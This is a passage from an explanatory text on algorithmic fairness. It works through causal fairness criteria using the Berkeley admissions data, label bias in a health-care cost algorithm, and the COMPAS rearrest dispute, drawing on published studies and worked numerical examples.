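| Both paths justified | men 60, women 50 | men 30, women 20 | 25 | 0 |
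| Sex deleted from the model | 57.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 10 |

The first and third rows, demographic parity and calibration, are the two ends of the range. Judging some causal paths fair and others unfair gives a score between the two, which is miscalibrated by one point for each point of the admission gap it leaves out.

The bottom row shows why the size of a permitted effect matters. That model does not use an applicant's sex, so its scores can depend on sex only through the department, the path that this university accepts. But its scores differ by 35 points between the departments, although moving from one to the other changes a person's chances by only 30. The department partly acts as a proxy for sex, as engine power did in car insurance. The effect of sex along the accepted path is therefore 17.5 points instead of 15. This violates causal predictive parity, but the model would pass a test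 that only forbids the direct path.

Plečko and Bareinboim also prove why calibration lies at one end of the range. They split the difference in average outcomes between members of different groups who have the same score into two terms. The first is the attribute's effect on the outcome among people with that score, which the designer cannot change. The second depends on which people receive the same score. Calibration requires the second term to cancel the first, so the designer has to build the attribute's effect on the outcome into the score.

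One test of the idea used American census data from 2018 to predict whether government employees earned more than the median of $42,000. An ordinary model reproduced a large direct effect of sex in favour of men and was close to calibrated. A model adjusted to remove the direct and indirect effects came closer to demographic parity but was less well calibrated. Pay depends partly on employers' decisions, as admission depends on a university's, so the ordinary model was close to calibrated partly because it repeated a difference that employers may have had no good reason to make.

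Applying a cut-off to scores can enlarge even a permitted effect, as with the model that would admit everyone to Berkeley's departments A and B and nobody to the other four. *Mind the Gap* therefore distinguishes weak business necessity, which covers only the effect already present in the outcome, from strong business necessity, which also covers what the cut-off adds. Berkeley could hardly claim strong necessity, because a university doesn't need four of its departments to admit nobody.

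A protected attribute can be associated with an outcome without affecting it. In an example from Chiappa and Isaac, education influences both religious belief and hiring, so an employer who looks only at education hires members of different religions at different rates. Chiappa and Isaac see no problem with this. Plečko and Bareinboim require a judgement of business necessity for these associations too, and without that requirement their range would not reach demographic parity.

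The rule can also miss direct effects that cancel out across departments, because it compares averages. Suppose for now that no hidden factor influences both the choice of department and admission. If the six Berkeley departments had admitted women at the men's rates, 30 per cent of the women would have got in, the same share as actually did. The average direct effect on the women is therefore zero, and the whole 14-point gap arises through the choice of department. Yet women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's in department A, and three and four points lower in C and E. A model that copied all these differences would still meet the requirement of no direct effect. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to average direct effects in general.

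The average also depends on whether it is weighted by the men's or the women's choices of department. At the women's admission rates in each department, 51 per cent of the men would have got in instead of 45, so the direct effect weighted by the men's choices is seven points in favour of women. An auditor should therefore look at each department separately as well as at the average.

### What a gap in error rates consists of

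Equalised odds looks only at the total difference in error rates between groups, and several causal paths may contribute to it. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, show how to separate them. Take the men whom a committee rejected, and suppose a model wrongly predicts admission for some of them. The direct part is the change in this error rate if the model read "woman" instead of "man" and every other input stayed the same. The indirect part comes from changing the men's other features, such as department, to what they would have been had these men been rejected women. The spurious part comes from differences between the groups that sex does not cause. In their notation,

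ER = ERᵈ − ERⁱ − ERˢ,

where ER is the gap in error rates and the three terms are its direct, indirect and spurious parts. The minus signs arise because the last two terms measure a change in the opposite direction, from women to men.

Models that use different variables can have the same total gap in error rates. Suppose that knowing an applicant's sex, department or some background trait is always enough to infer the other two. Three models that each use only one of these variables then have exactly the same gap, although only one model uses sex.

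In a simulation with two groups, Zhang and Bareinboim trained an ordinary model and a second one constrained to have half the gap in false positive rates. The gap fell from −0.476 to −0.238, and accuracy stayed at 90.4 per cent. But the direct part of the gap rose from 0.381 to 0.620. By the formula, the other two parts together contributed about −0.86 in both models, so the gap shrank only because the second model relied more heavily on group membership, which offset more of that amount.

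Zhang and Bareinboim constrained a third model to halve each part separately, and it reached the same total gap with 90.1 per cent accuracy. This one simulation shows that a smaller gap is no evidence of less direct discrimination, though it cannot show how often equalised odds has this side effect. Checking a real model is harder because estimating the three parts requires a causal graph and is possible only for some sets of input features.

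### What the Berkeley data can settle

The usual conclusion about Berkeley assumes that nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of department and admission. Bhadane and colleagues recall that the statistician William Kruskal objected to this assumption in the 1970s and gave state of residence as an example of such a factor.

Comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department could miss bias, as some invented figures show. Suppose a department admits 60 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women from California, and 30 and 20 per cent of those from elsewhere. Californians make up one third of its male applicants and two thirds of its female applicants. The department then admits 40 per cent of each sex, although women's chances are ten percentage points lower than those of men from the same place. A second department could have the same bias against women but prefer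 applicants from outside California by the same margin, and Californians could make up two thirds of its male applicants and one third of its female applicants. Men and women would then be equally likely to come from California overall, and comparing admission rates would show no bias in either department.

Bhadane and colleagues therefore looked for a test that allows for such hidden factors. For each department, the test takes the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, and the same share for women, and keeps the larger. It does the same for those who applied there and were rejected, then adds the two numbers. If the sum exceeds 1 for any department, sex must have had a direct effect on admission, given the rest of their causal assumptions. If no sum exceeds 1, the data fit some model without a direct effect, but they may also fit models with one.

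The six departments passed with near certainty, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that these data leave the fairness of the decisions "undecidable". The definitions of fairness they considered, based on the graph, on interventions and on counterfactuals, all led to the same test, so a subtler definition of this sort would not have helped.

The conclusion is right, but the test could hardly have given any other result. The largest sum, for department C, is about 0.32. If every department had admitted all its male applicants and none of its female applicants, the largest sum would still have been only 0.44, because applicants of both sexes applied to several departments. Hidden factors could in principle explain even that pattern, for example if men applied only where they were good enough and women only where they were not. Passing the test is therefore no evidence in Berkeley's favour.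 To learn more, one would need records of applicants' qualifications, residence and other possible common causes, or a good reason to think that such causes mattered little.

### Who decides which paths are fair?

Even complete records would not show whether the path through the department is fair. One argument for accepting it is that applicants choose where to apply. Loftus and colleagues call this an assumption of free will and "a judgement call", though one many analysts would make. They also note that applicants do not choose the gender norms they grow up with or the number of role models in a field. Bickel's remark on socialisation weakens the argument from choice but does not refute it, because people can still make their own choices under pressures they did not choose.

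Chiappa and Isaac focus on the institution's responsibility rather than the applicant's choice. Rejecting more women because of the departments they choose might be fair with respect to the college's responsibility, but unfair with respect to society's if social discouragement kept women out of the other departments. This approach is more useful than asking how freely the women chose, because it directs attention to what each institution can change.

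An admissions committee in a crowded department cannot change how girls grow up. In the numerical example above, correcting its scores for the choice of department gives a woman six points more than an equally qualified man in the same department, which is odd because he chose the same crowded field and faces the same shortage of places. A university, by contrast, has some control over how many places and how much money each department gets. If the fields that women choose are crowded because the university funds them poorly, the university is partly responsible for the arrow from department to admission. The path through the department can therefore be fair in a score that ranks applicants within one department, and unfair in a review of how the university distributes its places.

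Plečko and Bareinboim leave it to social consensus and the law to decide which paths are unfair, and in their main example a court decides. American law, as they describe it, is stricter about the direct path than the others. The disparate treatment doctrine prohibits using the protected attribute in a decision, but the disparate impact doctrine, which resembles the EU's rule on indirect discrimination, lets an organisation defend a practice as a business necessity.

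Where neither law nor consensus settles whether a path is fair, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish a sceptical view from a benevolent one. On the sceptical view, every path from the attribute is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it, so Berkeley would have to justify the influence of department. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable except those through a designated proxy, such as a person's name, so a rejected applicant would have to show what was wrong with that influence. The sceptical view is the better default for admissions, because the university has the files and knows why some departments have so few places.

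## Health-care spending: when the record of the outcome is biased

Berkeley's files recorded the committees' decisions correctly, whether or not the decisions were fair. Hospitals, however, often want to predict who will be seriously ill, but their most convenient data show how much each patient cost to treat. If race affects how much treatment people get for the same illness, a prediction can match recorded costs in every group and still be wrong about who needs care.

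### An algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm studied by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. American health systems use it to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which offer people with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Places are expensive, so they should go to the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe that benefit in advance, and health systems assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

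The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the current year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

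The score was roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was not calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The number of diagnoses depends partly on who gets to see a doctor, but clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

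The score could be calibrated for cost but not for illness because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, they cost $1,801 a year less on average. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include discrimination, mistrust between Black patients and the health system, and barriers that come with poverty, such as problems with transport and childcare. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they had a Black doctor.

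To measure the effect on enrolment, they simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This often-quoted result does not predict what a better algorithm would do, because the simulation used illnesses that would not yet be known at the time of prediction and never moved sick white patients up from below the threshold.

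### Training on other outcomes

The more practical evidence comes from three new models. They differed only in their target, which is the recorded outcome a model learns to predict. Researchers often call the target the label, and they call errors in it that differ between groups "label bias". None of the models used race. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

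| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The patients ranked highest by predicted illness accounted for less of the spending but more of the illness than those ranked highest by predicted cost. Whether the illness model is less accurate therefore depends on which outcome it is judged against, as it did with law school grades.

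Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a new target that combined cost with illness, which cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The inputs and the training method stayed the same.

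### Historical bias and measurement bias

The attribute A can enter a record in two ways. Under historical bias, A affects the true outcome, and the record may report that outcome correctly. The woman who defaulted because a prejudiced employer had turned her away is an example. Under measurement bias, A affects the record of the outcome by some route other than the outcome itself. Spending is such a record of medical need, and arrests may be such a record of offending. Writing Y for the true outcome and Y* for the recorded one, the graphs are

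historical bias: A → Y → Y*,

measurement bias: A → Y* ← Y.

The protected attribute A is an ancestor of the recorded outcome Y* in both graphs. Someone who mistakes the record for the true outcome will therefore apply Loftus and colleagues' argument in both cases and conclude that the outcome should not be the prediction target. But when the only bias is in the measurement, there is nothing wrong with predicting the true outcome.

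The record does not show which graph is correct. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, includes a simulation of lending, first published in 2023, that makes the reason easy to see. In a simplified version, let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let people repay if their score for creditworthiness is high enough:

true score = α × income − hA + noise,

recorded score = true score − mA + further noise.

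Here h is the historical bias and m the measurement bias. Women might repay less often because discrimination has left them worse off, or they might only appear to, because bank clerks allow men more time before recording a missed payment. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

recorded score = α × income − (h + m)A + noise.

*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) also simulates loans with a separate term for each bias. The designer of a simulation can set the two terms, but a bank that knows only its customers' income, sex and recorded repayments can learn at most their sum, h + m. The bank needs outside information to separate them.

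Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discussed this health algorithm in a 2020 *Nature* article, which Stoyanovich and Wood include in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Kusner and Loftus recommend using experiments and expert knowledge to choose between causal models that fit the data equally well. If the data do not include patients' access to care, the modeller has to work out how ethnicity affects access and how access affects cost.

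The kind of bias in a record also depends on what the prediction is for. If an insurer only wanted to forecast its bills, cost would be the true outcome, and the effect of race on it would be historical bias. For care management programmes, need is a better target than cost because the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises. The manufacturer had some reason to choose cost, since the programmes aim partly to save money, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that they do not reduce costs overall.

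### When one case in five goes unrecorded

Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, half of them frail. In both groups, 60 per cent of frail patients and 20 per cent of the others need extra care. The records are complete for group 0 but miss a random fifth of the cases in group 1.

| | Group 0, frail | Group 0, others | Group 1, frail | Group 1, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
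| In need | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Recorded as in need | 30 | 10 | 24 | 8 |
| Score calibrated to the record | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A model given each patient's group and frailty learns the scores in the bottom row. These scores match the record exactly, but a score of 0.48 in group 1 corresponds to a 60 per cent chance of need. If the programme takes everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it enrols all the frail patients in group 0 and nobody in group 1.

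Enrolling the frail patients of both groups would satisfy equalised odds and calibration with respect to true need, but an auditor who relied on recorded need would object. Of the enrolled patients, 60 per cent in group 0 have a recorded need, compared with 48 per cent in group 1. The false positive rate also looks too high in group 1, where the programme enrols 26 of the 68 patients without a recorded need, compared with 20 of 60 in group 0. The auditor would therefore advise the hospital to enrol fewer patients from group 1, whose needs it already overlooks.

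The true positive rate is the only measure that the biased record does not distort. It is 75 per cent in both groups whether calculated from recorded or true outcomes, because the missing cases are a random sample of all cases. If the records missed mainly frail patients, this rate would be wrong too.

Even a perfect prediction of the record would miss 8 of the 40 patients in group 1 who need care.

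### Experiments with biased records

Baumann found the same problem in the lending simulation. As clerks' leniency towards men increasingly distorted the record, the model stayed calibrated to recorded repayments but became less calibrated to true creditworthiness. Equalising true positive rates did not help, because the correction used the distorted record, and the distortion mostly changed the records of borderline borrowers rather than a random sample. Deleting sex from the model helped, as did demographic parity, but men and women in this simulation were equally creditworthy, and no other variable revealed a borrower's sex. When men and women really differed in repayment, demographic parity made the predictions less accurate and widened some of the other gaps between the sexes.

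How well the other variables reveal the group also matters in real data. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven datasets, changed a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative in the training data, and compared true positive rates on unaltered test data. The gap between men and women rose from 8 to 21 points when the model predicted high income, and from 1 to 9 points when it predicted disease from chest X-rays. The gap between ethnic groups in employment data stayed at 5 points.

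The X-rays predict a patient's sex almost perfectly and the income data predict sex well, but the employment data predict ethnicity poorly. A model that cannot distinguish the groups spreads the error over both. In the worked example, it would give every frail patient a score of 0.54, which understates everyone's need equally. The health algorithm excluded race but used past costs, which already reflected unequal access to care.

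Ceccon and colleagues compared this damage with the effect of leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data. Falsifying a fifth of the group's positive outcomes widened the gap significantly in four of eight comparisons, while leaving the group out did so in only two. A hospital therefore gains little from collecting more records of an underserved group if those records have the same flaw. The test data were the original datasets, which may contain biased records of their own, so the experiment measures only the effect of the added bias.

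A developer who knows how a record is biased can correct for the bias during training. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, let a neural network predict the true outcome and add a short program that describes how the true outcome becomes the recorded one. Training compares the program's output with the record. In the example, the program would multiply the predicted need in group 1 by 0.8, so the network would have to predict 0.60 for frail patients to match the recorded 0.48.

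The method needs to be given the share of cases missing from the record, here 20 per cent, from an outside source or from a sample with both true and recorded outcomes. It cannot learn this share from the record alone, because a true need of 60 per cent with a fifth of cases missing produces the same recorded rate as a true need of 48 per cent with none missing. In simulations with the correct share, the method did about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes, and small errors in the share did little harm. It also kept real differences between groups, which methods that imposed demographic parity removed.

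In the same simulations, Adriaensen and colleagues handled historical bias differently. They trained the network on the unaltered data, then adjusted each person's features to what they might have been without discrimination. They compared the results with a simulated world without that discrimination, a comparison that real records cannot provide.

Adriaensen and colleagues also tested the correction for biased records on real data about 856 students. Annotators had predicted which of them would pass an exam, after other researchers had primed the annotators to underrate male students. Since the exam results were known, the team could train their method on the annotators' predictions and test it against the actual results. It predicted those results better than rival methods for reducing bias. When the team tested against the annotators' predictions instead, the rivals wrongly looked better.

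Without any true outcomes, an auditor can at most look for suspicious patterns. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) consider software that learns to outline skin lesions from outlines drawn by people. If annotators draw looser outlines on darker skin, the usual overlap score does not show where the error is. Their audit looks for places where a model confidently disagrees with the human outline and compares how often this happens in each group. They warn that these disagreements may be the model's own mistakes, and that in a dataset with only one outline per image, differences between groups cannot be attributed to bad outlines alone.

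### Replacing the target or removing the effect of race

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers should change the data they give the algorithm and need not change how they fit it. The hospital would still require calibration, but for illness rather than spending. This requires a measurement that race affects only through illness, recorded for enough patients to train a model. Diagnoses meet this condition imperfectly, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The hospital does not need to know why Black patients cost less, and it needs race only to check the result.

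Removing the effect of race from predicted costs requires a causal model and a judgement about which causal paths are unfair, though it does not require better measurement. Removing every effect would have harmed Black patients in this case. They cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 compared with $7,540) because they were sicker, although they cost less than equally sick white patients. A score independent of race would have cut their share of automatic places from 17.7 per cent to about 12 per cent, which was their share of the sample.

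A path-specific correction could remove only the shortfall in spending on equally ill patients, for instance by adding $1,801 to each Black patient's predicted cost. This would improve the selection. But the hospital needs data on illness to estimate the shortfall, and with those data it can predict illness directly. The correction would also add the same amount for every Black patient, regardless of their access to care, and nothing for a poor white patient who struggles to get to a doctor.

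Choosing a new target does not help when the bias is historical. A more accurate record of loan defaults would still include the default of the woman whom the employer turned away. Better measurement also does not settle whether a prediction should reproduce a real effect of race on illness.

### Accurate records or equal groups?

Without a better measurement, people have to make assumptions about how well the record reflects the outcome. Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian described two extreme assumptions, which Baumann summarises. Under "what you see is what you get", measurements reflect people's real characteristics closely enough that any distortion is irrelevant to fairness. Under "we are all equal", the groups are alike in those characteristics, so any difference in their measurements comes from biased measurement. The first assumption supports calibration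 to the record, and the second supports demographic parity.

Neither assumption describes historical bias, in which unfair treatment has created real differences between groups. Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi therefore added the assumption that groups have equal potential but injustice has kept some people from realising it. Someone who wants to predict only the fair components of loan default makes a similar assumption.

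"We are all equal" is true of the worked example, where both groups have the same need. For the hospital's patients, both of Friedler and colleagues' assumptions were false. Costs were a distorted measure of need, and the groups were not equally ill, since Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.2. Assuming that costs reflected need would have left the algorithm as it was, and assuming that the groups were equally ill would have reduced the number of Black patients who got help. The hospital did not have to choose between these assumptions, because its medical records were better evidence of illness than its bills.

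## COMPAS: the argument applied to rearrest

The hospital could replace its bills with medical records, but a criminal court has no comparable option. Judges want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, but nobody keeps a record of all the crimes each person commits. The statistical tools courts use therefore predict rearrest, and a defendant with a high score may be held in jail until trial. If police are quicker to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, race affects the recorded outcome.

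### What each side measured

The best-known of these tools is COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant). It rates a defendant's risk of rearrest from 1 to 10, using a 137-item assessment, the defendant's age and earlier arrests. Scores of 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race is not an input. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Chiappa and Isaac give the results.

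| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest rate | 52% | 39% |
| Share labelled medium or high risk | 58% | 33% |
| False positive rate (labelled medium or high risk, no rearrest) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (labelled low risk, rearrest) | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white defendants who were not rearrested to have been labelled medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that defendants in the same risk category had roughly the same rearrest rate whatever their race. Both were right about the numbers, but no realistic label could have met both standards, because the rearrest rates of Black and white defendants differed by 13 percentage points.

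The labels differ by 25 points between the groups, almost twice as much as the rearrest rates. Calibration tends to produce this effect. Write v for the rearrest rate among people whom a label flags, and w for the rate among everyone else. If v and w are the same in both groups, then

difference in flag rates = difference in rearrest rates / (v − w).

In Broward County v was about 0.6 and w about 0.3, so an exactly calibrated label would have turned a 13-point gap into one of more than 40 points. The actual gap was smaller because the label was only approximately calibrated when medium and high risk were combined. The figures in the table imply that, among defendants with the same label, the rearrest rate was five to seven points higher for Black defendants. Judged by rearrest alone, the label slightly understated their risk.

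### Policing as an unfair path

Chiappa and Isaac argue that both sides chose inappropriate criteria. Police concentrate patrols and stops in a few neighbourhoods, often ones where many residents are non-white or poor. In the graph Chiappa and Isaac propose, race affects rearrest along two paths. One runs through the number of earlier arrests, and the other runs through neighbourhood but is drawn as direct because the data do not record neighbourhood. Under the rule they also apply to Berkeley, one unfair path rules out both criteria, so it does not matter that the two conflict.

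Their argument counts against calibration to rearrest but not calibration to reoffending. If policing affects only whether an offence leads to an arrest, the bias is in the measurement, as it was with hospital bills, and predicting offences would still be a reasonable goal. A simple model shows how badly calibration to arrests can fail. Suppose a person commits λ offences a year, police make an arrest for a share q of them, and arrests occur at random at a rate of λq a year. The chance of at least one arrest in the next two years is then 1 − exp(−2λq).

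| Person | Offences per year | Share leading to arrest | Expected arrests in five years | Chance of rearrest within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, heavily policed area | 4 | 10% | 2 | 55% |
| Bob, lightly policed area | 8 | 5% | 2 | 55% |
| Cat, lightly policed area | 4 | 5% | 1 | 33% |

Ann and Bob have equally long records and the same chance of rearrest, so a calibrated score is the same for both, although Bob offends twice as often. Ann and Cat offend equally often, but Ann gets a much higher score. An auditor who compares people with equal records will find nothing wrong, because heavy policing raises Ann's past and future arrests in the same proportion.

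Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a case in which a test resembling calibration works. If police find contraband less often when they search minority drivers than when they search white drivers, they are probably searching minority drivers on weaker grounds. The comparison is informative because officers do not decide whether a car contains contraband. But they do decide whom to search, so a model calibrated to search records may simply reproduce their double standard. Arrests fall between these cases because they usually require some evidence of an offence but also depend on where officers are and what they choose to do.

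### Do arrests reflect offences?

The answer differs by type of crime. People don't normally report drug possession or drunk driving, so police discover these offences by patrolling and stopping people. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) uses a national survey that asks people about their own offences and arrests. Among men who admitted drug offences or drunk driving in the previous year, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested for these offences. Chiappa and Isaac's argument depends on this pattern.

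Police usually learn about violent crime from a victim or witness, and the evidence on racial differences in arrest for these crimes is mixed. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato et al., 2021) analysed police reports of violent offences in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Whether police were more likely to arrest white or Black offenders, and by how much, depended on the characteristics of the crime. Arrest rates also varied widely between places and types of offence.

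If police arrest a larger share of one group's offenders, arrests overstate that group's violent offending relative to the other's. This difference could arise even if officers treat the groups alike, for example if a larger share of one group's offences took place where police solve fewer crimes. Police reports also omit offences that nobody reported.

COMPAS has a separate score for violent offences, but the dispute centred on the score for rearrest of any kind, which combines offences with different patterns. If Black and white defendants in Broward County reoffended equally often, police would have had to catch Black reoffenders a third more often to produce rearrest rates of 52 and 39 per cent. Such a difference is conceivable for some offences, given survey data on drug arrests. The Broward data contain only arrests, so they cannot show how much of the 13-point gap came from policing.

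Zilka and colleagues estimated how much unequal arrest rates matter for four other risk tools. They calculated scores for 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, from their arrest records. They then compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age, matching them first by arrests and then by estimated offences. To estimate offences, they divided each group's arrests by its arrest rate. If police made 20 arrests in a group and one offence in 20 led to an arrest, the group had committed 400 offences, 380 of them unrecorded. A simulation distributed the unrecorded offences among the group's members, giving more to those with more arrests.

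The table shows how much higher Black people scored, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Tool | Matched by arrests | Matched by estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

When people are matched by arrests, the tools look nearly neutral, for the same reason that Ann and Bob get equal scores. The gaps are several times larger when people are matched by offences. Zilka and colleagues think drug and drunk-driving arrests probably explain why the Public Safety Assessment's general score has a larger gap than its violence score.

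Some increase was inevitable once the simulation gave white people more unrecorded offences per arrest, so the study's contribution is its estimate of the size of that increase. The estimate is rough, because it applies national arrest rates to one Texas county and nobody knows which individuals committed the unrecorded offences. It changed little when the team varied the assumptions about how to distribute those offences. For Hispanic people, for whom there was less data, the gap did not grow in the main simulation, and other assumptions gave quite different results.

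Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the field in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* and found that most tests of risk tools in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. They also found little research that had tried to measure how much bias in arrest records ends up in the scores.

### Separating the effects of race on the score

Plečko and Bareinboim used the Broward data to estimate how much each kind of path contributes to the gap between groups. In their graph, race can affect rearrest directly and through a defendant's juvenile offences, earlier adult offences and the seriousness of the current charge. Age and sex may be associated with race but are not caused by it, and they affect every other variable in the graph.

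The gap then has direct, indirect and spurious parts, like the gaps in error rates that Zhang and Bareinboim separated. Here the direct effect keeps a white defendant's record and charge fixed, the indirect effect changes only those, and the spurious effect comes from differences in age and sex. The table gives the estimates in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals, and positive numbers mean more rearrests or more predictions of rearrest for non-white defendants. (In the original the indirect and spurious effects have the opposite sign, because they describe a switch from non-white to white.)

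| Effect | Actual rearrest | COMPAS | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6.00 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
| Indirect | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Spurious | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 2.75 ± 1.22 |
| Sum, the gap between groups | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

The adjusted prediction comes from an imagined court case in which the court decides that a prediction may reflect differences in age and sex but no direct or indirect effect of race. Plečko and Bareinboim then use an algorithm that alters the data to remove both forbidden effects. The remaining gap in the adjusted prediction comes almost entirely from age and sex, as the court required.

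The estimates for actual rearrest show no direct effect of race. This need not contradict the direct path from race to rearrest in Chiappa and Isaac's graph, as the model of Ann and Bob illustrates. If police treat one group more harshly both before and after the prediction, people with equal records have equal chances of rearrest, and the effect of policing appears as an indirect effect through the record, so the direct effect could be zero however unequal policing was.

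Plečko and Bareinboim read the indirect effect of five points as a sign of bias in the real world, but it also does not prove that policing was unequal. Longer records among non-white defendants could reflect more arrests for the same conduct, more offences, or both. Separating these would require knowing how often people offended. If past discrimination led to more offences through poverty, the bias would be historical, and a more accurate record would not remove it.

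COMPAS shows a direct effect of race of six points. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that COMPAS violates the American doctrine of disparate treatment, which forbids using race in a decision, but COMPAS does not receive a defendant's race. Their direct effect includes every influence of race that does not pass through the recorded offences or the seriousness of the charge, including any influence through other answers in the 137-item assessment. The result is evidence that the scores differ by race more than these records explain, but it does not show that Northpointe used race.

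The direct and indirect effects in the table add up to the whole causal effect of race, which is about 14 points for COMPAS and five for actual rearrest. This difference is more damaging to COMPAS, because under the business necessity rule from the Berkeley example, a permitted effect must be the same size in the prediction as in the outcome. COMPAS would therefore fail even if the court permitted every path. Some of the excess may come from turning scores into labels.

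Plečko and Bareinboim also built predictions for four versions of the court's decision about which effects to permit. When the court permitted neither the spurious nor the indirect effect, the prediction came closest to demographic parity and was worst calibrated. When it permitted both, the prediction was furthest from demographic parity, but it was the best calibrated and predicted recorded rearrests most accurately. Most of the change came from permitting the indirect effect, through criminal records. Permitting the spurious effect, which reflects differences in age and sex, mattered little. How well calibrated the prediction is therefore depends mainly on whether one thinks a longer record is a fair reason to predict rearrest.

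### Without the assumption of no hidden causes

All these estimates assume that no unrecorded factor influences two or more of the variables, apart from whatever links race with age and sex. Childhood poverty, for example, could affect both a person's criminal record and their later arrests. The researcher would then mistake part of poverty's influence for an effect of the record.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, dropped this assumption. They used partial identification, which gives a range of values compatible with the data instead of a single estimate. They first used an algorithm to search for causal graphs that fit the data, allowing for hidden common causes, and ruled out implausible arrows, such as one from a person's criminal record to their race. They then sampled many models that fit the resulting graph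 and recorded the effect of race in each.

In the graph obtained for COMPAS, no chain of arrows leads from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects of race are therefore exactly zero, and the whole difference between Black defendants and everyone else is spurious. About 49 per cent of Black defendants had a score above 5, compared with about 24 per cent of others. The estimated spurious effect of 23 to 28 percentage points is this 25-point gap with some uncertainty. Under this graph, COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race.

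The result is hard to reconcile with the six-point direct effect, although Plečko and Bareinboim group defendants differently, comparing white defendants with everyone else. Rho and colleagues warn that a different search algorithm or different variable definitions could produce a different graph. For instance, they recorded the number of earlier offences only as "more than two" or "two or fewer", which discards much of the information in a criminal record.

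They also consider the spurious effect unfair, even though counterfactual fairness permits it. Their example of a possible hidden common cause is a defendant's postcode, which a risk tool might infer and use against Black defendants. But race affects where Americans live, through segregation and housing discrimination, so it makes more sense to draw an arrow from race to postcode. The path would then be causal, and the same score would fail counterfactual fairness. The way people enter the data could also create a spurious association. Everyone in it has been arrested, and if police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, the Black and white defendants may differ in ways that race did not cause, as law students might.

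When the graph does allow an effect, the method shows that these data can establish little about it. Being over 30 rather than under 30 could directly reduce the chance of a high score by as much as 24 percentage points, or have practically no effect. Concluding from the Broward data that race affects the COMPAS score requires assumptions about the graph that the data cannot confirm.

### Hedden's coins

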